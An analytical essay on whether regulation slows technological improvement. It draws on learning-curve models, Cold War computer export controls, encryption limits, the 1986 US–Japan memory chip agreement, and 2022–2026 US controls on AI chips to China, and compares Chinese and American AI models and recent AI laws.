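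Size is also hard to separate from regulation. A solar panel design needs to pass standard safety tests once, and the factory can then make millions of copies, whereas a nuclear reactor needs a licence for each site and the public has much more to fear from a mistake. Even within a solar installation, the price of the panels has fallen much faster than the cost of installing them on American roofs. Installation is hard to automate because houses differ, but it also needs local permits.

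### How regulation and engineering combine

The two explanations are compatible, because the harm a rule does depends on the technology. Suppose engineers try one change at a time, each attempt takes a month, and a regulator adds a month of review. A technology that needs ten attempts to reach a certain cost gets there ten months late, while one that needs 1,000 gets there 83 years late. In practice, companies would work in parallel or give up, but reviewing every change still does the most harm where progress depends on many redesigns.

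The comparison changes if we look at cost on a fixed date. In the model, halving the number of attempts doubles the cost of a technology whose parts are independent. If three parts change together, the cost is only 26% higher, because most of the lost attempts would have failed. The simpler technology ends up further above the cost it would have reached, but it can catch up with far fewer attempts.

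Regulation can delay a technology without slowing its rate of improvement. If the number of attempts doubles every three years and a rule permanently halves that number, the technology stays three years behind where it would have been but improves at the same rate. A rule slows improvement only if it reduces the growth rate of attempts or makes each doubling of attempts yield less improvement.

Licensing can raise *d* by connecting parts that engineers had kept separate. If a company that changes a pump also has to prove again that the pipe and the tank are safe, it may be cheaper to redesign them together. Raising *d* from two to three would reduce the learning rate from 29% to 21%. With attempts doubling every three years, the cost would halve every nine years instead of every six. After 30 years, it would be about three times as high as without the rule.

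Rules can also make it easier to improve one part of a system without changing the others. When the FCC let customers plug registered equipment into the telephone network, it set technical standards for the connection. A modem designer who met them could then change the rest of the modem without asking the telephone company to change anything.

Governments license products that can kill people, and many of these are large or have parts that affect one another in ways that are hard to predict. Such products would probably improve slowly even without a regulator. A simple comparison of regulated and unregulated technologies would therefore exaggerate how much regulation slows improvement, even if every measurement were correct.

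### What data would separate the two causes?

Researchers would need long records of cost or performance for many technologies, not estimates from patents. They would also need to know, for each one, how many units companies had built, how long an attempt takes, and which parts have to change together. Engineers already map how parts depend on each other in individual products, and McNerney and colleagues include such a map for a car's brake system.

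Word counts are a poor measure of regulation for this purpose. A better measure would be the time and money it takes to get one design change approved, and it would also count the changes that companies abandon because approval would cost too much. Abandoned changes seldom leave a public record, so researchers would have to find them through company files or interviews.

The 30 technologies that Singh and colleagues used for calibration are probably too few to settle this question. If half were heavily regulated and half were not, regulation would have to reduce improvement rates by roughly a third for a simple comparison to detect it reliably, because the rates vary so widely even after allowing for centrality. Smaller effects can still matter over several decades, as the French example shows.

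Close comparisons would need fewer cases. Researchers could track the same kind of software in telephones and in pacemakers, where engineers use similar tools but only the pacemaker software needs a medical regulator's approval. If the pacemaker software improves more slowly, the cause can't be the general difference between software and physical products, although pacemaker makers would have reason to be more careful even without a regulator. Researchers could also keep the regulator the same and vary the design, for example by tracking small and large medical devices under the FDA.

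The current reform of American nuclear regulation will not easily separate the effects of regulation from those of engineering, because companies are introducing smaller reactors with more factory-made parts at the same time as the rules change. If those reactors turn out to be cheap, deregulation and smaller units will both be plausible explanations. The cost of a large conventional reactor under the new American rules would be more informative, as would the cost of a series of small ones in a country that kept its old rules.

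## Have export controls and AI laws slowed computing and AI?

Export controls allow a comparison because they limit one country's access to a technology while other countries keep using it. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, yet the leading Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones. This seems to offer only limited support for Kurzweil's view that technology keeps advancing despite regulation, because Chinese companies obtained many restricted chips anyway, and governments use export controls to hold back a buyer, not the technology itself.

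### Computers in the Cold War

In 1949, the United States and its allies set up a committee, known as CoCom, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union and its satellite states. Members agreed on a list of restricted goods and could block one another's exports. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) cite the "woeful state" of Soviet-bloc technology when the bloc collapsed as evidence of CoCom's effect. CoCom was probably only part of the cause. Soviet planners gave factories little reason to innovate, and from the late 1960s they chose to copy IBM's designs, which kept their machines years behind. Although CoCom lasted until 1994, computing in the rest of the world improved faster in 1985–95 than in any other decade on record, so if the controls slowed the world's best computers, the effect was too small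 to see.

The US government decided which computers to control by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992, an American company needed a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times that limit, so the government had to keep raising it. The table shows the limit above which exports to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia needed a licence.

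| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| February 2000 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Over these six years the threshold rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computing halved about every 13 months in the same period, so officials raised the threshold almost as fast as the technology improved. A threshold that rises like this can keep a buyer a few years behind the best machines, but it doesn't slow the improvement of the buyer's computers.

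Some buyers got around the limits. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them at a nuclear weapons laboratory. After two years of negotiations, it agreed to move them to a nearby commercial centre. A congressional committee found in 1999 that Chinese buyers were linking less powerful machines together to get the speed they could not buy in a single machine.

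The controls had not clearly become useless when the government relaxed them in 1996, since they still restricted access to the most powerful computers. The government acted partly because a Stanford University study had concluded that sales of the affected computers could not be controlled. *Export Controls* (1998), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the study lacked evidence for this conclusion. GAO's testimony on the same decision, also titled *Export Controls*, added that China, India and Russia could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from other foreign suppliers, and that the computers they made themselves were probably limited.

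### Encryption

Until 1996, American law classed strong encryption as a weapon. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Americans could buy web browsers with 128-bit keys, but export versions generally had only 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, mostly using idle time on about 120 workstations.

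A fixed limit on encryption key length allows less and less security as computing gets cheaper, because each halving of the cost of computing cancels one bit of the key. In the late 1990s, the government allowed some exports with 56-bit keys, up from 40 bits. At the pace of progress in computing then, it would take about 18 years to cancel the 16 extra bits.

Cryptographers continued to invent and publish better methods despite the controls. Strong encryption was also available abroad. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote a free program called PGP, which spread to other countries over the internet soon after its release in 1991. His company later published the code as printed books, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned them. The government lifted most of the limits in January 2000. That October, its standards agency chose a Belgian design as the new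 American encryption standard.

The law made widely used products worse without holding back the best encryption. Ordinary users bore most of the harm, since many relied on the weak export versions without knowing it. Some of that harm lasted for years. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the short export keys, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

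### The 1986 agreement on memory chips

The semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan did affect the world's best price-performance, at least for a while. It covered DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip. *Measurement of DRAM Prices* (Flamm 1993) reports that Japanese companies made 80% to 90% of the DRAM sold worldwide, so rules for those companies worked almost like rules for the whole market.

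Between early 1984 and mid-1985, the price of a 256-kilobit memory chip fell from $31 to $3, and American manufacturers accused their Japanese rivals of selling below cost. The United States and Japan then reached an agreement under which the US Department of Commerce set a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter, based on that company's costs. Japan's trade ministry enforced these minimums by pressing companies to produce less and delaying export licences for those that refused.

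The first minimum prices relied on old production data, so the American price of a 256-kilobit chip had almost doubled by late September 1986, according to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*. Better data brought the price down the next quarter, but it then rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Flamm writes that memory prices had been falling for twenty years and that these were the first large, sustained increases in the industry's recorded history. The price gap between countries became so wide that people smuggled chips into the United States by car. A full boot held about 25,000 chips, and Irwin calculates that one trip could save a buyer more than $40,000.

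The agreement was only one cause of the 1988 price increase, which Irwin attributes mainly to a surge in demand from computer manufacturers and secondarily to Japanese production cuts. EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, also had minimum prices, but their price did not jump. American companies had never stopped making them, so Japanese producers had much less power to raise the price. This suggests that minimum prices did the most damage where one country's companies controlled the supply.

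Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, criticizes the agreement's price floor for ignoring the learning curve. A company may want to sell a new chip at a loss to gain experience and cut its costs sooner. A minimum price based on current costs forbids this. The floor also did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer companies could buy memory for less than their American competitors could.

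The agreement probably interrupted the fall in memory prices for about two years, but it did not stop the chips from improving. In 1988, Japanese companies reportedly earned $1.2 billion from chips that held four times as much data as the 256-kilobit model. According to Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, high prices also sped up the entry of South Korean companies, which the agreement did not cover. American computer manufacturers organized against the price floor, and the two governments dropped it in 1991.

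### American controls on AI chips

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to sell its most powerful AI chips, and much of the equipment for making such chips, to China. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, responded by selling slower versions that stayed just within the limits. A year later, the government tightened the limits to cover most of those versions too.

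Since then, American policy has both loosened and tightened. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce a rule that the previous administration had issued in its last days, which limited where companies could send advanced chips. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* quotes an industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may then have reached Chinese-linked companies outside China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* announced that officials would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, rather than presume that they would refuse them.

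That change could have greatly increased China's supply. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the new rule might allow up to a million H200s, with about four times the computing power of the chips Chinese factories could make in 2026. But investingLive (2026) reported that by late May, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, while China's government had not approved any deliveries. It wanted companies to support Chinese chipmakers. In July, a senior American official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). For at least part of 2026, then, both Chinese policy and American law limited the supply of these chips.

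Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could still rent time on them in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls such cloud access a "path of least resistance". Since November 19, 2026, the newest American rule has required companies to get a licence to provide it. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials see a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule can't yet have had much effect on Chinese AI.

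Smuggling has been extensive. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. The research company SemiAnalysis estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips to use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached the country, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses one to two kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. This would be several times the number of comparable chips that China's own factories can make in a year.

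The limits on chipmaking equipment may have had more effect than the limits on chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the smallest features on the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. Each machine weighs more than 100 tonnes and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running, so smuggling one is far harder than smuggling chips. The lack of these machines helps explain why Chinese output of advanced chips was still so small in 2026, although Chinese companies might have been behind anyway.

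Export controls and AI laws have not visibly slowed improvement in the world's best chips. Performance per dollar has kept rising by about 50% a year, and Nvidia has had plenty of customers outside China.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of the gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. The best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days later these models reached the same scores as closed models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models.

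The gap is larger on other measures. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* research put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. On a general index of ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap in its cybersecurity tests was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed to four to seven months.

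| Estimate | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka: Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General | 3 |
| Raschka: Amazon Ergo (United States) | General | 6 |
| Epoch AI, average for 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

The measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

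Nobody knows how large the gap between American and Chinese models would have been without the chip controls, so the gap does not measure the controls' effect. Without them, Chinese models might have been level with American ones or ahead, or they might have been just as far behind, since American companies started earlier and earn more from their models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a newsletter essay, argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

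Open-weight models can be well behind closed ones even without chip controls. American developers can buy any chip they can afford, yet Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi. Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model released in 2023, scored about half as well as OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo in a comparison by SemiAnalysis. The comparison with Chinese models is imperfect, since Amazon and Meta may have put less effort into these models than Chinese companies put into theirs.

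Chinese developers also benefit from the work of companies that the controls don't restrict, since they can read American research and train their models on answers from American models. Following closely behind may take much less computing power than leading. If so, the controls could have little effect on the gap between American and Chinese AI and still make it hard for a Chinese company to take the lead.

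Export controls may also have an effect that test scores would not show, because companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. A company with too few chips may build an excellent model but then have to limit how many people can use it or how long it can work on each problem. Comparing total use or revenue might therefore reveal more about the effect of the controls than comparing the best scores.

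The closed models in these comparisons are only those that the public can use. American companies have stronger models they have not released, so the gap between the best models in each country may be larger than three months.

The trend in the gap is more informative than its size, because the gap should be widening if the controls had made Chinese models improve more slowly. AISI found it narrowing in cybersecurity. The results so far fit a delay or no effect better than a slowdown. A slowdown could still appear, because Chinese companies have relied on smuggled, rented and stockpiled chips, and the supply of some of these may shrink.

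### AI progress under the first AI laws

AI as a whole has been improving very fast. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models. The tasks are mostly software tasks, so other abilities may be improving at different rates.

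Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built a model, summarize its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models also have to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only in August 2026. It can now demand information, restrict a model's sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

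California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to describe their safety tests when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

Unlike a reactor builder or a drug company, an AI developer can normally release a product under both laws without a regulator's permission. The laws rely mainly on disclosure and on tests that developers run themselves. Rapid progress in AI since 2025 shows that developers can publish safety plans and still improve their models quickly, but it is very weak evidence of how fast AI would improve if it needed the kind of approval that medicines do.

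Even a substantial delay would be hard to detect. At METR's rate, if every new model were held back for two months, the longest task that the best public model could complete would be about a third shorter. METR's estimates for individual models have often been uncertain by a factor of two or more, so a difference of that size could easily go unnoticed. Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because nearly all the leading American developers do business in both California and Europe. A lasting change in the doubling time would be easier to see, since task length now doubles three or four times a year.

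Both laws define the most powerful models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶. If AI chips keep improving at their present pace, the hardware cost of reaching a fixed threshold will fall to a tenth in less than six years. Lawmakers will then have to either raise the threshold or regulate models that have become ordinary, as officials who controlled computer exports did in the 1990s.

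### When companies hold models back

Developers also delay models for their own reasons. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

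No regulator ordered that delay, so it is not evidence that AI laws slow progress. The delay also wasn't very long, since a successor came out about a month after the planned date. But a company's own safety standard can become a legal duty, because under SB 53 California can fine a large developer that breaks its published safety plan. Companies may also hold a model back because they fear lawsuits or stricter laws.

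Delaying the release of an AI model affects the public first. Researchers inside the company can keep using the model and may build the next one with its help. The delay may therefore hardly slow the development of the best AI, much as cellular telephones improved elsewhere while the FCC's delays kept them from Americans.

### Could governments control AI if they tried?

The history of export controls supports two opposite predictions. One is that progress will continue because people will find a way around any rule. Chinese buyers linked weaker computers together in the 1990s, the encryption program PGP reached Europe in printed books, and Chinese AI companies have used smuggled and rented chips. AI should also be harder to control than earlier technologies. AI Impacts acknowledges that researchers can do much of the work remotely and that anyone can copy a finished system as software. Once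 a company has published an open-weight model, limits on chips can't undo the release.

AI Impacts nevertheless expects that governments could restrain AI, because only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of chip production. Training a leading model also takes a lot of expensive hardware, which is easy to track. The 1986 agreement supports this argument better than the Cold War controls do. Two governments raised memory chip prices around the world, without a police state, because the companies under their control made most of the supply. The price floor then collapsed because computer manufacturers lobbied against it, not because it was ineffective.

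Leaks in the present controls are only weak evidence that control is impossible. The United States chose not to enforce one rule, offered to sell China a chip it had previously refused to sell, and left renting chips abroad legal until November 2026. It also tried to hold back one country while encouraging AI at home. Under a worldwide limit, companies could not escape the rules by renting chips in foreign data centres. But such a limit would need agreement among governments that now compete, and it would have to deal with the millions of chips that companies already own.

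Better methods could also weaken such a limit by letting developers do more with the same chips. AI Impacts expects those improvements to slow dramatically under a long pause, as investors and researchers move to other fields. The controls on China are not a test of that prediction, because developers everywhere else could keep investing and improving their methods.
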